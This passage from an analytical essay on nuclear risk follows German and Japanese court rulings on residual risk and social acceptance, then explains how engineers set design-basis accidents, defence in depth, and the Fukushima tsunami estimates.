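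The court left the classification of terrorist attacks to the licensing authority and told the Schleswig judges to check whether the authority had adequate grounds for it. Winter's summary of the judgment, that terrorist attacks were not a residual risk, is therefore slightly too strong. The court did, however, mention the Interior Ministry's assessment that a deliberate crash was improbable but could be neither excluded in principle nor assigned to residual risk. Security officials had made this judgement without a frequency calculated by engineers, and it could change overnight without any change to the hall or the casks.

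Back in Schleswig, the neighbour argued that the radiation office had contradicted itself. In the licence it had accepted that after September 2001 nobody could call a deliberate crash practically excluded, but in court it had assigned the crash to residual risk. He also attacked its estimate of what a weapon would do to a cask, which relied on firing tests from 1992. With modern weapons, he claimed, the release could be up to ten thousand times larger. In 2003 an environmental activist had confessed to a similar attack, carried out in 1982 with armour-piercing rockets on a reactor under construction near Lyon.

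On 19 June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) annulled the licence because the office had not investigated properly, though the judges did not find that the store was unsafe. For example, the office had left out the crash of an Airbus A380, a very large airliner still in development when it granted the licence. An earlier Federal Administrative Court decision about a similar store at the Unterweser plant supported this ruling. *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2012) requires an authority to consider developments that it can foresee when it grants a licence, if the data allow at least a rough assessment.

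In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court refused to allow a further appeal, and the annulment became final. The neighbour had won after almost eleven years, but the spent fuel stayed six kilometres from his house because the state's nuclear supervisors ordered the operator to keep the casks in the hall while it sought a new licence. In 2021 parliament wrote the executive's primary responsibility for such assessments into the Atomic Energy Act, which will make it harder for others to win similar cases.

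### The collider and the end of the world

Meanwhile, a German woman living in Zurich had complained to the Constitutional Court that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. CERN, the European organisation for nuclear research near Geneva, about 220 kilometres from Zurich, was about to run the collider. It accelerates protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide at higher energies than any laboratory had reached before. She feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes that might grow, and argued that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left.

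Germany is a member of CERN, and the complainant wanted the courts to make the federal government press for limiting the energy to levels older accelerators had already used until somebody had refuted the warning empirically. The administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused. On 18 February 2010 a three-judge chamber of the Constitutional Court rejected her complaint as inadmissible. Although a few lines would have been enough, the chamber also explained what the state owes its citizens when the feared harm is as large as it can be (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

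The court starts from a sliding scale of harm and probability. At the far end of the scale, it holds that a scientific project may go ahead only if "apocalyptic" harm is practically excluded by the state of science and technology. The state must take suitable precautions where scientists discuss a comprehensible way in which catastrophic harm could occur, or where experts at least cannot completely exclude one. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop.

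Purely hypothetical chains of events, which no reasonable doubt within accepted science supports, fall below this threshold and count as residual risk. For these, the court repeats the Kalkar formula about socially adequate burdens and adds a reason specific to research. Experiments at the edge of knowledge can always produce surprises, so nobody could do large-scale basic research if the state had to rule out every one. In return, public bodies must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk.

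The complaint failed because the complainant had not coherently shown that there was a danger, which the court requires of anyone who wants the state to act. Pointing to isolated warnings, or demanding that the authorities refute them, is not enough. The court also asked for some engagement with the counterarguments and, in a field as advanced as theoretical physics, adequate expertise. The complainant had relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar" that, by her own account, nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The judges wrote that if such warnings were enough, people could stop any research project by inventing a danger to fit it.

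The judges did not accept that the size of the harm made up for these defects. Under the sliding scale, a greater harm lowers the probability that somebody has to show, but they must still show a connection between the experiment and the harm. Otherwise, whoever described the worst catastrophe would always win, even with no argument that it might happen.

The court also distinguished the collider from Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich. In those cases everybody agreed that the reactor would contain deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. At CERN the federal government denied that there was any hazard. It is reasonable that the owner of a plant with a core full of plutonium has to explain more about safety than someone whose activity has no acknowledged hazard. But the distinction also puts critics of a new technology at a disadvantage, because the less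 experience there is with it, the less accepted knowledge they can cite to support their warning and the easier it is to call the warning hypothetical.

### Does the strict standard survive deference?

The order is less strict when it describes the judges' own role. They may check the government's assessment but may not substitute their own, since courts cannot decide a scientific controversy. The government must consider all tenable scientific findings but need not follow every opinion, and it may rely on established scientific knowledge. If the only argument for a purely theoretical rival to the prevailing view is that no experiment has refuted it, a court has no objective reason to doubt the prevailing view.

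This is hard to reconcile with what the same judges said about doubts. If the prevailing view cannot falsify its rival, then arguably experts "cannot completely exclude" the harm, and the state should desist. The court did not have to choose between the strict standard and the deferential one, because both led to the same result on the lower courts' findings. Those courts had found that the minority claimed only that nobody had yet refuted its scenarios, while most scientists who had examined them considered them refuted.

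A harder case would arise if ten respected physicists published a detailed theory on which a new machine had a small chance of destroying the Earth, and ninety others found the theory far-fetched but could not say what was wrong with it. Under the strict standard, a government helping to pay for the machine would fairly clearly have to stop, because scientists are discussing a comprehensible possibility. The passage on deference does not contradict this if it covers only critics whose sole argument is that no one has refuted them. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the earlier passage would hardly ever apply.

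But the government still has to decide whether the ten physicists have a serious theory or merely an unrefuted one. If it decides wrongly, the court will check whether it consulted experts and considered the objection, but not whether the ten or the ninety are right. The government is therefore largely its own judge of whether it has met the very strict standard that binds it, even though it may have strong reasons for wanting the machine to run.

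Courts do not defer completely. The Münster judges looked for signs that the government had left relevant scenarios out of its assessment from the start, and found none. The Schleswig judges later looked for similar omissions at Brunsbüttel, found some, and annulled the licence for that reason. Judges don't have to settle the science to notice that an assessment left out an aircraft or an objection, and they can do this much more reliably than they can correct a probability. Their review therefore protects people from careless officials, but it does not help when diligent officials reach the wrong conclusion.

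The court also left open whether Germany must protect its citizens from dangers created by an international organisation it belongs to. A complainant with a better argument about the physics would have had to win on that point too.

### May parliament change its mind?

All these complainants wanted the courts to reject a risk that politicians or officials had accepted. In the next large case, the politicians no longer accepted the risk, and the power companies objected.

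In December 2010 parliament extended the operating lives of Germany's nuclear plants by twelve years on average. The Fukushima accident began three months later, and by August 2011 a new law had cancelled the extension and set fixed dates for closing every plant. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish-owned company Vattenfall complained that the law violated their right to property. They called the legislature contradictory and irrational, arguing that it had stopped accepting a known residual risk within months without learning anything new about German reactors.

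The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) accepted this account of the facts. It noted that opinion was largely unanimous that Fukushima had yielded no new findings about the risks of German plants, and that the law's supporters had not claimed any. It nevertheless upheld the cancellation on 6 December 2016. The court reasoned that whether to permit a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision, provided the legislature has adequate knowledge of the risks. Parliament may make the decision depend on public acceptance, and may respond to an event that has changed only how people feel about a danger.

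This supports reading "socially adequate" to mean that people must bear a residual risk because a legitimate authority has accepted it for them. Parliament withdrew its acceptance within eight months, although the limits of human knowledge had not changed. The companies' complaint of irrationality is also much weaker as a result. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million danger for cheap electricity can later decide, without contradicting himself, that the electricity is not worth it, even if the danger has not changed.

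Under the judgment, however, parliament cannot act on fear alone. The court declined to set a general rule on how far changing political values or growing public anxiety can justify a serious interference with basic rights. Such an interference always requires weighty public interests, based on a realistic assessment of the dangers behind the fears. Here the court found those interests in the reduction of the risk itself, since people would have to tolerate the residual risk for twelve fewer years and the plants would leave less radioactive waste.

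The court called this a very considerable reduction of risk, even though the licences had treated the harm as practically excluded. A small yearly risk adds up across many reactors and years, which helps explain the court's description. Winter reports a common understanding that a core meltdown with a leak in the containment had to be less likely than about one in a million per reactor and year. Germany had seventeen licensed reactors at the beginning of 2011. Twelve more years for each would have meant 204 years of operation, and at that frequency the chance of at least one such accident would have been about 1 in 5,000. Such an accident could make a region uninhabitable, so a parliament may reasonably decide to avoid that risk or, as the German parliament had the previous winter, to accept it.

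The Federal Constitutional Court held that the companies had no protected expectation that the December 2010 extension of their plants' operating lives would last, because it had existed for only a few months and they had given nothing in return for it. But RWE and Vattenfall also stood to lose the right to generate large amounts of electricity that a 2002 phase-out law had allotted to their plants. The court required a settlement for that loss and for investments made in reliance on the extension. In 2020 it found that the amendment Parliament had passed for this purpose did not fulfil the obligation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about 2.4 billion euros.

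People living near a reactor have no comparable way to make parliament reconsider. The court allowed the legislature to respond to changes in public feeling but did not require it to. A resident who became frightened after March 2011, with no new evidence about the local reactor, could vote and demonstrate but would have been unlikely to win a lawsuit.

### Does society accept volcanoes?

In Japan, judges have had to decide which risks society accepts without a statute that settles the question. The Ikata nuclear plant is on the island of Shikoku, about 130 kilometres from Mount Aso, a volcano on the neighbouring island of Kyushu. About 90,000 years ago, Aso erupted so violently that pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash) covered much of Kyushu and crossed the sea. Engineers cannot build a reactor that withstands such a flow, so the only effective precaution is to put the plant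 somewhere else.

Residents of Hiroshima, across the Inland Sea from the Ikata nuclear plant, asked for an injunction against its third reactor, and the Hiroshima High Court granted one on 13 December 2017. The court relied on the nuclear regulator's guide to volcanic hazards. If an operator cannot show that an eruption during the plant's life is sufficiently unlikely, and cannot estimate its size, the guide requires the operator to assume the largest eruption in the volcano's past. The judges found that the operator, Shikoku Electric, had not shown that flows from such an eruption were sufficiently unlikely to reach the site. They knew that eruptions on this scale occur only about once in 10,000 years in all of Japan, and that society might well tolerate the danger. But they held that a court may not use prevailing social attitudes to weaken a safety standard set by experts.

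Another panel of the same court lifted the injunction on 25 September 2018. In March of that year, the regulator's staff had published a note describing the risk of a giant eruption as socially acceptable. The new panel thought it unreasonable to assume, as the guide did, that volcanologists could predict the time and size of an eruption. It then considered what society accepts, noting that the state had taken no specific measures against a catastrophic eruption and that most people did not seem to regard the danger as a problem. The judges would not call the plant unsafe unless somebody produced solid grounds for expecting such an eruption while it was running. This put the burden on the residents, whereas in 2017 the operator had to show that the danger was small enough.

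The second decision has some merit. An eruption that sent pyroclastic flows as far as Ikata would kill enormous numbers of people even without a reactor there. Japan does not evacuate Kyushu, so it can hardly call the danger intolerable, and it would be odd to protect people from the radiation but not from the eruption itself.

But the inference from public inaction is weak. People cannot prevent Mount Aso from erupting, so their living with it reveals little about whether they would choose to put a reactor within its reach. The reactor may also make a large difference to someone in Hiroshima, if the flows stop short of the city but the radioactivity reaches it. The danger is not obviously smaller than those German regulators worried about. One eruption in 90,000 years would correspond to a frequency of about 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times the German figure for a severe release. A single eruption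 is a poor basis for an estimate, and geologists disagree about whether its flows reached the site, so the true figure could be much lower, but public indifference does not help to determine it.

In the German phase-out case, parliament had at least debated the question and voted. The Hiroshima panel inferred acceptance because Japan's parliament and most citizens had done nothing. But people may do nothing because they have weighed a danger and decided to bear it, or because they have never heard of it.

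The social-acceptance argument has largely prevailed in Japan since then. In January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court accepted that society tolerated the risk of a catastrophic eruption. It still stopped the reactor again, at the request of residents of Yamaguchi Prefecture, criticising the operator's survey of nearby faults and its estimate of the ash from a smaller eruption of Aso. It lifted this injunction in March 2021. In March 2025 the district courts in Hiroshima and Matsuyama dismissed full lawsuits against the plant.

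## How do engineers choose the events a plant must withstand?

Most of the judges in these cases started from an engineers' list of the accidents a reactor should survive, and asked whether officials had dealt properly with whatever was missing from it. Nuclear engineers have made such lists in much the same way since the 1960s.

### From a list of faults to a design basis

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive water through a core of hot uranium fuel. Control rods can stop the chain reaction in a few seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long afterwards, and the fuel will melt if nothing carries that heat away. Engineers therefore begin by listing "initiating events", which could upset the balance between the heat the core produces and the heat the plant removes. For example, a pump could stop, a pipe could crack, a control rod could shoot out of the core, or a storm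 could bring down the power lines. Engineers find these events by asking, system by system, what would happen if each part failed, and by reading reports of mishaps at other plants.

The list is long and there are many more possible combinations, so engineers group the events by what they do to the plant. All leaks from the cooling circuit go into one group, because they all leave the core short of water. In each group, engineers then look for a bounding case, an event so severe that a plant able to cope with it should also cope with the rest. For leaks, the traditional bounding case is a clean break of the largest pipe, with water pouring out of both ends.

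Next, the engineers deliberately make the bounding case worse. They assume that the reactor was running slightly above full power, that the outside electricity supply fails at the same moment, and that one important safety component, such as an emergency pump, does not start. German engineers usually also assume that a second pump is out for repair and that the operators take no helpful action for the first half hour. All of this is very unlikely to happen at once, but the pessimistic assumptions compensate for what the engineers do not know about how the equipment and the operators will behave.

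Then they calculate whether the safety systems can handle these events. Under American rules, for example, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below about 1,200 °C, and a person at the edge of the site must not receive more than a fixed dose of radiation. If the plant fails the test, the engineers change the design and calculate again. Courts can also use dose limits to decide how much precaution the law requires. In the 1981 lectures by Benda and colleagues, Benda reported that the German Federal Administrative Court, in a case about the Stade plant, had treated the limits in the radiation protection ordinance as the outermost boundary of the required precaution, beyond which the residual risk from radiation began.

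Everything else is outside the design basis, including events too rare to make the list and familiar events with more failures than the rules require engineers to assume. For example, the design basis covers a broken main pipe with one failed pump, but not the same break with every pump failed, which will probably melt the core.

The search for a bounding case is a weak point in this method, because an event can be the worst in one respect and not in another. A large break empties the cooling circuit quickly, but it also lowers the pressure, so powerful low-pressure pumps can refill the circuit. After a small leak, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps, and the operators have more to do and more chances to make mistakes. A 1979 German risk study found that human error in dealing with small leaks contributed most to the frequency of core melts. The large break, which had shaped the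 design of the safety systems, contributed less. The Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the interim report of a parliamentary commission on nuclear policy, counts this finding among the successes of risk analysis.

### One accident to stand for all the others

The first generation of reactor engineers designed each plant to withstand a single bounding case, the accident that seemed worst. In the United States they called it the maximum credible accident, and in Germany the *größter anzunehmender Unfall* (GAU), the greatest accident that one has to assume. According to GRS, in the technical half of Roller's volume, engineers in the 1960s concentrated on one accident because they knew too little about how complicated accidents start and how their effects interact.

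In the American version, analysts decided how far a reactor had to be from the nearest town by assuming that the core had released all its radioactive noble gases and half its iodine into the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Only a meltdown could release that much. Oddly, they also assumed that the containment stayed intact and leaked no faster than its designers intended, so they ignored the damage a meltdown could do to the building.

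This scheme depended on the word "credible", which nobody had defined numerically. An accident that broke the containment was worse than the maximum credible accident, so by definition it was not credible. Engineers later replaced the single accident with a range of design basis accidents, although American regulators kept a "Class 9" for accidents that applicants did not have to consider. The German term GAU originally described an accident that the plant was supposed to survive, but in everyday use it came to mean any catastrophe. Journalists then coined "Super-GAU" for an accident that the plant did not survive.

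### A river has no largest flood

A plant has a largest pipe, so the worst possible pipe break is easy to identify. The worst natural hazard is harder to identify because a slightly higher flood, for example, is nearly always possible. Engineers have to set a limit, and there are two common ways of doing so.

Engineers can take the worst event on record and add a margin. American rules require designers to consider the most severe natural events reported for the site and its surroundings, with an allowance for the short and patchy record. Or engineers can choose an exceedance frequency and estimate the event that goes with it. French designers of river plants used to take the thousand-year flood and add 15 per cent to its flow. Since 2014 the association of Western European nuclear regulators has asked for an exceedance frequency of no more than one in 10,000 per year for each natural hazard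 in the design basis. River records are much shorter than 10,000 years, so engineers have to extrapolate from them, which makes the estimates uncertain.

These figures are easy to misread. A "thousand-year flood" can arrive next spring and again the spring after. With a yearly probability p, the calculation used for the sea-wall town gives a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of at least one flood above the design level in n years. For a plant that runs for 40 years:

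| Yearly chance of a flood above the design level | One site, 40 years | At least one of 50 independent sites, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 18% |

The owner of one plant can reasonably regard a 0.4 per cent chance of a flood above the design level in 40 years as small. For a regulator with 50 sites, the chance of at least one such flood in that time is nearly one in five, even if every estimate is right. If each of the 50 plants faces five independent natural hazards, including flooding, and the designers set the limit for each at one in 10,000 per year, the chance that at least one limit is exceeded within 40 years rises to about 63 per cent.

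The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*, written after the Fukushima accident, overlooks this arithmetic. It describes American plants as built for the worst natural events of the past 10,000 years, whether recorded or only estimated, and concludes that an earthquake and tsunami so far beyond the design basis "should not happen in the United States." The description is generous, given how short the American records are. Even if it is accurate, each site has about a one in 10,000 chance per year of an event worse than any in that period. Over 40 years at 50 independent sites, the chance of at least one such event is again 18 per cent. The society's conclusion is therefore much too confident for a whole country, though it is reasonable for a single plant.

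Real sites are not fully independent, since plants on the same coast may face the same wave. According to the American Nuclear Society's figures, the tsunami of March 2011 exceeded the design level at three Japanese plants. This clustering lowers the chance that at least one plant is affected in a given year, but it does not lower the average number affected over the centuries. It also means that the authorities may have to deal with several damaged plants at once.

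Regulators can accept a frequency of one in 10,000 for a flood while demanding a much lower one for a large release of radioactivity, because water above the design level does not necessarily cause an accident. Whether a plant meets the lower figure depends on how it responds once water passes the design level, which the design basis flood alone does not determine.

### The breeder accident on both sides of the line

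In the 1970s, engineers everywhere left a melting core outside the design basis for pressurised-water reactors. They could not do so as easily for SNR-300, the fast breeder at Kalkar. Losing the cooling water in an ordinary reactor slows the chain reaction, but in SNR-300 the chain reaction could speed up if the liquid sodium coolant boiled away in the core or if melting fuel slumped together into a denser mass.

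The engineers worried most about an accident in which the pumps stopped and both shutdown systems failed. Within seconds the sodium would start to boil, the power would rise and the fuel would melt. The chain reaction would die out if the melted fuel scattered, but if it gathered, a burst of power could turn fuel and sodium into vapour, which would push against the reactor vessel from inside. Engineers call this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the physicists Hans Bethe and J. A. Tait, who worked out its theory in the 1950s.

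SNR-300's designers gave it two separate shutdown systems. One dropped nine rods into the core from above, and the other used springs to pull three jointed rods up from below. In most cases a single rod would have been enough to shut the reactor down. The designers also prepared for both systems to fail. They built the vessel to withstand a release of 370 megajoules of mechanical energy, about as much as 90 kilograms of TNT, and planned a cooling device underneath to catch molten fuel. The design basis therefore included an accident in which the core destroyed itself with a release of 300 megajoules, but not the same accident with a release of 500.

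Parliament had decided in December 1978 that SNR-300 should not start up without a further vote, and it set up a commission to prepare that vote. The commission had two risk studies, by groups that had failed to agree on a joint one. GRS calculated that if the core destroyed itself, the vessel would still hold in about two-thirds of cases. It put the chance of exceeding 370 megajoules at roughly one in 100 million per year. A group of critics under the physicist Benecke found that molten fuel would often fall back and restart the chain reaction, releasing well over 370 megajoules.

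In September 1982, eleven of the sixteen members of the Bundestag commission recommended letting the reactor operate. The majority was convinced that a release above 370 megajoules could be "practically excluded" and that the designers therefore did not have to plan for it. It found no important aspect of the accident that specialists had overlooked. It also had serious complaints about the critics' study. Specialists from GRS and the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre had shown by simple hand calculation that some of the study's results were physically inconsistent, and seven members alleged that it confused diameters with radii.

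The five members of the minority replied that both studies agreed the accident could release more than 370 megajoules, and that GRS itself had conceded nobody could prove otherwise. Its reassuring figure rested partly on a survey of about a dozen experts, all of whom had worked on breeders. The figure for the shutdown systems was no better supported. GRS gave each system one chance in 10,000 per year of failing. The chance of both failing together would then be one in 100 million if they were fully independent, and one in 10,000 if they always failed together. GRS chose one in a million, halfway between on a logarithmic scale. The minority accepted that the engineers' instincts might well be right, but outsiders had no way to check them. Those instincts were also harder to trust because Birkhofer, who directed the GRS study, sat on the commission and voted with the majority.

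The minority also objected to calling the remaining risk small. The GRS analysts thought it improbable that they had missed anything important. But the probability of missing an accident is different from the probability that the accident happens, so one they missed could still be common.

Both sides admitted that the line between negligible events and the rest was a matter of judgement. Nine members of the majority wrote that nobody can prove such a subjective decision correct, but they saw no alternative because the effort that goes into safety is always finite. The minority concluded that politicians should therefore draw the line, with the wider interests of society in view. This seems right, at least for a line that decides how large a catastrophe the public may face. Engineers are the best judges of what a vessel can hold, but not necessarily of whether 370 megajoules is enough.

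The minority's own proposal was less convincing. The minority set the probabilities aside as unreliable and compared reactors by the largest damage each could do. For SNR-300 it estimated about 300,000 later deaths, roughly seven times the GRS figure, assuming that up to a third of the plutonium would escape. It did not assume a full release because that would take an effort that even a saboteur was unlikely to make. This was still a judgement about what is too improbable to consider, though it excluded much less.

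### Levels of defence

The dispute about 370 megajoules was about how strong one barrier should be. Engineers also ask what remains if a barrier fails, and they arrange a plant's protection in successive levels, an approach they call defence in depth. The international scheme has five:

1. Sound design, good materials and careful operation keep faults from arising.
2. Control systems catch a disturbance early, for example by reducing power when a pump slows down.
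3. Safety systems deal with the design basis accidents.
4. If the safety systems fail, the crew uses other equipment to prevent a core melt or limit its effects.
5. If radioactivity escapes, authorities outside the plant shelter or evacuate the population.

The design basis in the narrow sense ends at the third level, as did the early German scheme. According to GRS, in the technical half of Roller's volume, the German Reactor Safety Commission in effect created a fourth level in the 1970s when it introduced protection against aircraft crashes and explosions. The commission then assigned another rare event to that level, an ordinary disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down.

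In the 1980s a second German risk study found that plants had reserves beyond their design limits. Even after the safety systems had failed, the crew would usually have enough time to prevent a meltdown by using other equipment in ways its designers had not planned. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, German operators prepared such measures in advance, along with others to limit the effects of a meltdown if the crew could not stop it. For instance, they fitted many plants with filtered vents so that the crew can relieve pressure in the containment before it bursts.

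The levels protect a plant only to the extent that they fail independently. A flood that disables the emergency pumps of level three may also disable the switchboard that level four depends on and block the roads needed for level five. Adding a different kind of equipment can therefore help more than adding another copy of the same machine. At Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 5 and 6 kept their cooling because one emergency generator survived the tsunami. It was air-cooled and so did not need seawater pumps.

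### What the rules now require beyond the design basis

For a long time regulators encouraged most fourth-level measures but did not require them. Current international standards require many of them in new plants through the design extension conditions, which are of two kinds. In one, several things go wrong but the fuel stays largely intact, as when a plant loses the power grid and its emergency generators together. In the other, the core melts, and the designers have to show that the containment still holds.

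The proof required for a design extension condition is less strict than for a design basis accident. Engineers may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, need not assume a further random failure, and may count on ordinary equipment if it is likely to survive. This is a sensible compromise, since a second full set of pessimistic assumptions would turn the design extension into a larger design basis. But two plants that are both shown to cope with a loss of all power may have different margins.

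Some accidents would overwhelm any provision. If the reactor vessel bursts, or a hydrogen explosion tears the containment open early on, there may be no time for emergency measures. The standards require the practical elimination of such sequences. In principle, every accident then belongs to the design basis, the design extension or the practically eliminated group, but designers can only classify accidents that somebody has thought of.

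The European Union wrote a similar aim into law in July 2014, when it amended its nuclear safety directive in response to Fukushima. Member states must ensure that plants are built and run to avoid two kinds of release. The first would require emergency measures outside the plant but leave too little time to carry them out. The second would require protective measures that could not be limited in area or time, such as the permanent evacuation of a region. This objective applies in full to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, which produce nearly all of Europe's nuclear electricity, it is a reference for making reasonably practicable improvements, so owners can still argue that an improvement is too expensive.

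The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for an extreme external event that cuts off all alternating current and the normal supply of cooling water to every reactor on the site at once. The order did not specify the event. Whether the cause is a flood, a storm or something unforeseen, the crew must keep the fuel cool, first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and finally with equipment from outside. The industry set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which can deliver to any plant within about a day.

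This approach needs no list of causes and no estimate of their frequency, and a portable pump is far cheaper than a new sea wall. But the pump must survive the event, and people have to connect it, perhaps at night and among debris. When the commission turned its order into a permanent rule in 2019, it required operators to protect the portable equipment against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. Two of the five commissioners objected. They wanted the rule to use the newer hazard estimates that operators had prepared after Fukushima, some of which were higher. The majority preferred to deal with those plant by plant. So a flood above the design level, which is the kind of event the pumps are meant for, might reach the shed where the operator keeps them. Operators can reduce this danger by storing several sets in different places, as industry guidance recommends.

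### "Practically eliminated" and "practically excluded"

The engineers' phrase sounds much like the "practically excluded" of the Kalkar ruling, and in both the adverb allows for less than certainty. However, the two phrases serve different purposes.

The court was concerned with a result, whether harm was to be expected from the plant as a whole, and left the method to officials and the state of science and technology. Practical elimination, by contrast, is a claim about one sequence of events, which the designers have to name and then prove impossible or extremely unlikely. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide on the subject, a low calculated frequency is not sufficient by itself, and the designers should point to features of the plant that prevent the sequence.

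The engineers' term therefore requires more but covers less, because it applies to one sequence at a time. A designer may deal successfully with each of twenty sequences and still leave a total risk twenty times as large as the risk from each. The two terms also have different consequences. An engineer who has practically eliminated a sequence has a reason not to build further protection against it. When a court finds damage practically excluded, the neighbours have to tolerate the remaining risk.

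In 1982 the majority of the Bundestag commission used the court's words to describe an engineering boundary. It is doubtful that a release above 370 megajoules at SNR-300 would count as practically eliminated today. Such a release was not physically impossible, and even Reuschenbach and Pfeiffer, commission members who voted for the reactor, wrote that the limit did not rest on laws of nature alone. A release with a one in 100 million chance per year would be extremely unlikely, but the designers would also need high confidence in that figure, and a survey of a dozen breeder specialists is weak evidence for it.

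### What a cutoff gains and what it costs

The majority at Kalkar was right that some cutoff is unavoidable, because no plant can be protected against everything. Money and engineers' time spent on a one-in-a-billion accident cannot be spent on a one-in-a-thousand accident, and every additional system needs maintenance and can itself go wrong.

A cutoff also gives everyone something specific to check. An inspector can establish whether a wall is six metres high and whether a pump starts within thirty seconds, but can hardly establish whether a plant is "as safe as possible". The operator knows when the work is finished, and a neighbour who thinks six metres is too low can argue in court for seven. Without a stated limit, the authority might make new demands for ever or, perhaps more likely, quietly stop making any.

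Problems start when people treat the design basis as the limit of what they need to consider. A designer who has proved that a plant survives the required six-metre flood has no obligation to find out what happens at seven metres. The effects of exceeding the design basis may vary greatly between hazards. In March 2011 the earthquake shook parts of Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa up to 25 per cent harder than their design basis. The American Nuclear Society reports that the safety systems still worked for about an hour, until the tsunami came, though a Japanese parliamentary inquiry could not rule out some earthquake damage at one reactor. The tsunami was far above the design level at Fukushima Daiichi, and it disabled most of the emergency power within minutes.

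The difference arose partly because the water exceeded its limit by much more than the shaking did. But earthquake damage also tends to increase more gradually than flood damage. Engineers add an allowance at several stages when they design a pipe support for a certain force, and steel bends before it breaks, so a somewhat stronger earthquake usually does somewhat more damage. A flood more often brings a cliff edge effect, as in the town with its pumps in the cellar. A plant can therefore be much better protected against one hazard than another, even when both have the same exceedance frequency. International standards now call for an extra margin against natural events beyond the design basis, at least for the equipment that provides the last protection against a large release from the core.

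Analysing accidents beyond the design basis need not be expensive, and it can reveal cheap improvements. When GRS calculated what would happen at SNR-300 above 370 megajoules, it found that the outer containment would start to leak badly at an overpressure of 0.6 bar because of a few weak spots around an access lock. Strengthening them would raise the limit to 0.9 bar at modest cost. Without the change, by the minority's estimate, the worst accident would do at least three times as much damage. Nobody had needed to make this calculation for the design basis accidents. GRS then based its results on the stronger containment, although the licence application still provided for the weaker one.

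## Why was Fukushima not built for the tsunami that struck it?

In 1966 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained the first permit for the Fukushima Daiichi plant with a design basis tsunami of 3.1 metres. By April 2008 TEPCO had a calculation in which a tsunami reached 15.7 metres at one edge of the site. Some of its engineers wanted to plan sea defences, but their superiors asked for another study first. TEPCO was still waiting for the results when the tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011.

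Most of the heights below come from the IAEA's 2015 study, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. They are relative to a datum at the port of Onahama, 50 kilometres south of the plant, where the average high tide is about 1.5 metres above it.

| Year | Estimate or event | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Design basis, from the Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.7 m |
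| 2008 | Trial calculation from the government's earthquake forecast | 8.4–10.2 m at the pumps, 15.7 m at the southern edge |
| 2008–09 | Trial calculation for the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | Standard method with new data on seabed and tides | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | Tsunami of 11 March | 13.1 m at the shore, about 15.5 m on the site |

The pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres, the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and those of reactors 5 and 6 at 13 metres.

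### A coast with no great tsunami on record

TEPCO took as its design basis the 3.1 metres that the water had reached at Onahama in the tsunami from Chile's magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960. Nearby faults seemed less of a threat because nobody had recorded a great earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima, although tsunamis had reached 38 metres further north. TEPCO dug the site out of a bluff about thirty metres high. Lower ground made the cooling system cheaper to build and reduced the electricity needed to pump seawater up to the plant.

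The records TEPCO relied on covered only a few centuries. A tsunami with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year has a 67 per cent chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of not occurring in any given 400 years. The absence of such a tsunami from a record of that length is therefore weak evidence that none will occur.

The IAEA points out that engineers elsewhere allowed for this by assuming an earthquake somewhat larger than any on record and placing it at the nearest possible spot, or by looking at similar coasts in other countries. Either method would have given TEPCO a wave height close to its later estimate of 15.7 metres. The criticism is a little unfair to the engineers of 1966, since the IAEA's guide to this practice dates from 1979. It applies better to the following decades, because TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami hazard until 2002.

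### Two opinions about the trench

In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which included employees of TEPCO and other power companies, published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. Analysts take historical earthquakes, vary their position, depth and angle in a computer model, and keep the highest wave. The committee included no earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got a maximum height of 5.7 metres, which would have put the pump ledge under 1.7 metres of water, so it raised the pump motors. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew of the new figure but never formally reviewed it, and the design basis in the licence stayed at 3.1 metres.

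Five months later a government committee of seismologists published a forecast for the same trench. The Supreme Court of Japan's *原状回復等請求事件* (2022), a judgment on the state's liability for the accident, describes the forecast. The committee counted three earthquakes since 1600 that had shaken the land only weakly but raised large tsunamis. Those of 1611 and 1896 struck north of Fukushima, and that of 1677 struck to the south. Because one plate slides under the other in much the same way along this whole stretch of the trench, the committee concluded that another such earthquake, of about magnitude 8.2, could occur anywhere in it, and put the chance at about 20 per cent in thirty years.

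Three earthquakes in roughly 400 years average one every 133 years, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−30/133), or 0.20, of at least one in 30 years. Each earthquake breaks about a quarter of the stretch, so if all parts are equally exposed, the part off Fukushima would have one about every 530 years.

According to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment published by Courts of Japan, the Cabinet Office objected to the forecast before its release. It said nobody could guarantee that such an earthquake would happen in places where none had occurred, and urged careful debate before anyone spent large sums on such an uncertain basis. The seismologists added a warning about the limits of their data, and in March 2003 they graded their confidence in the location and probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

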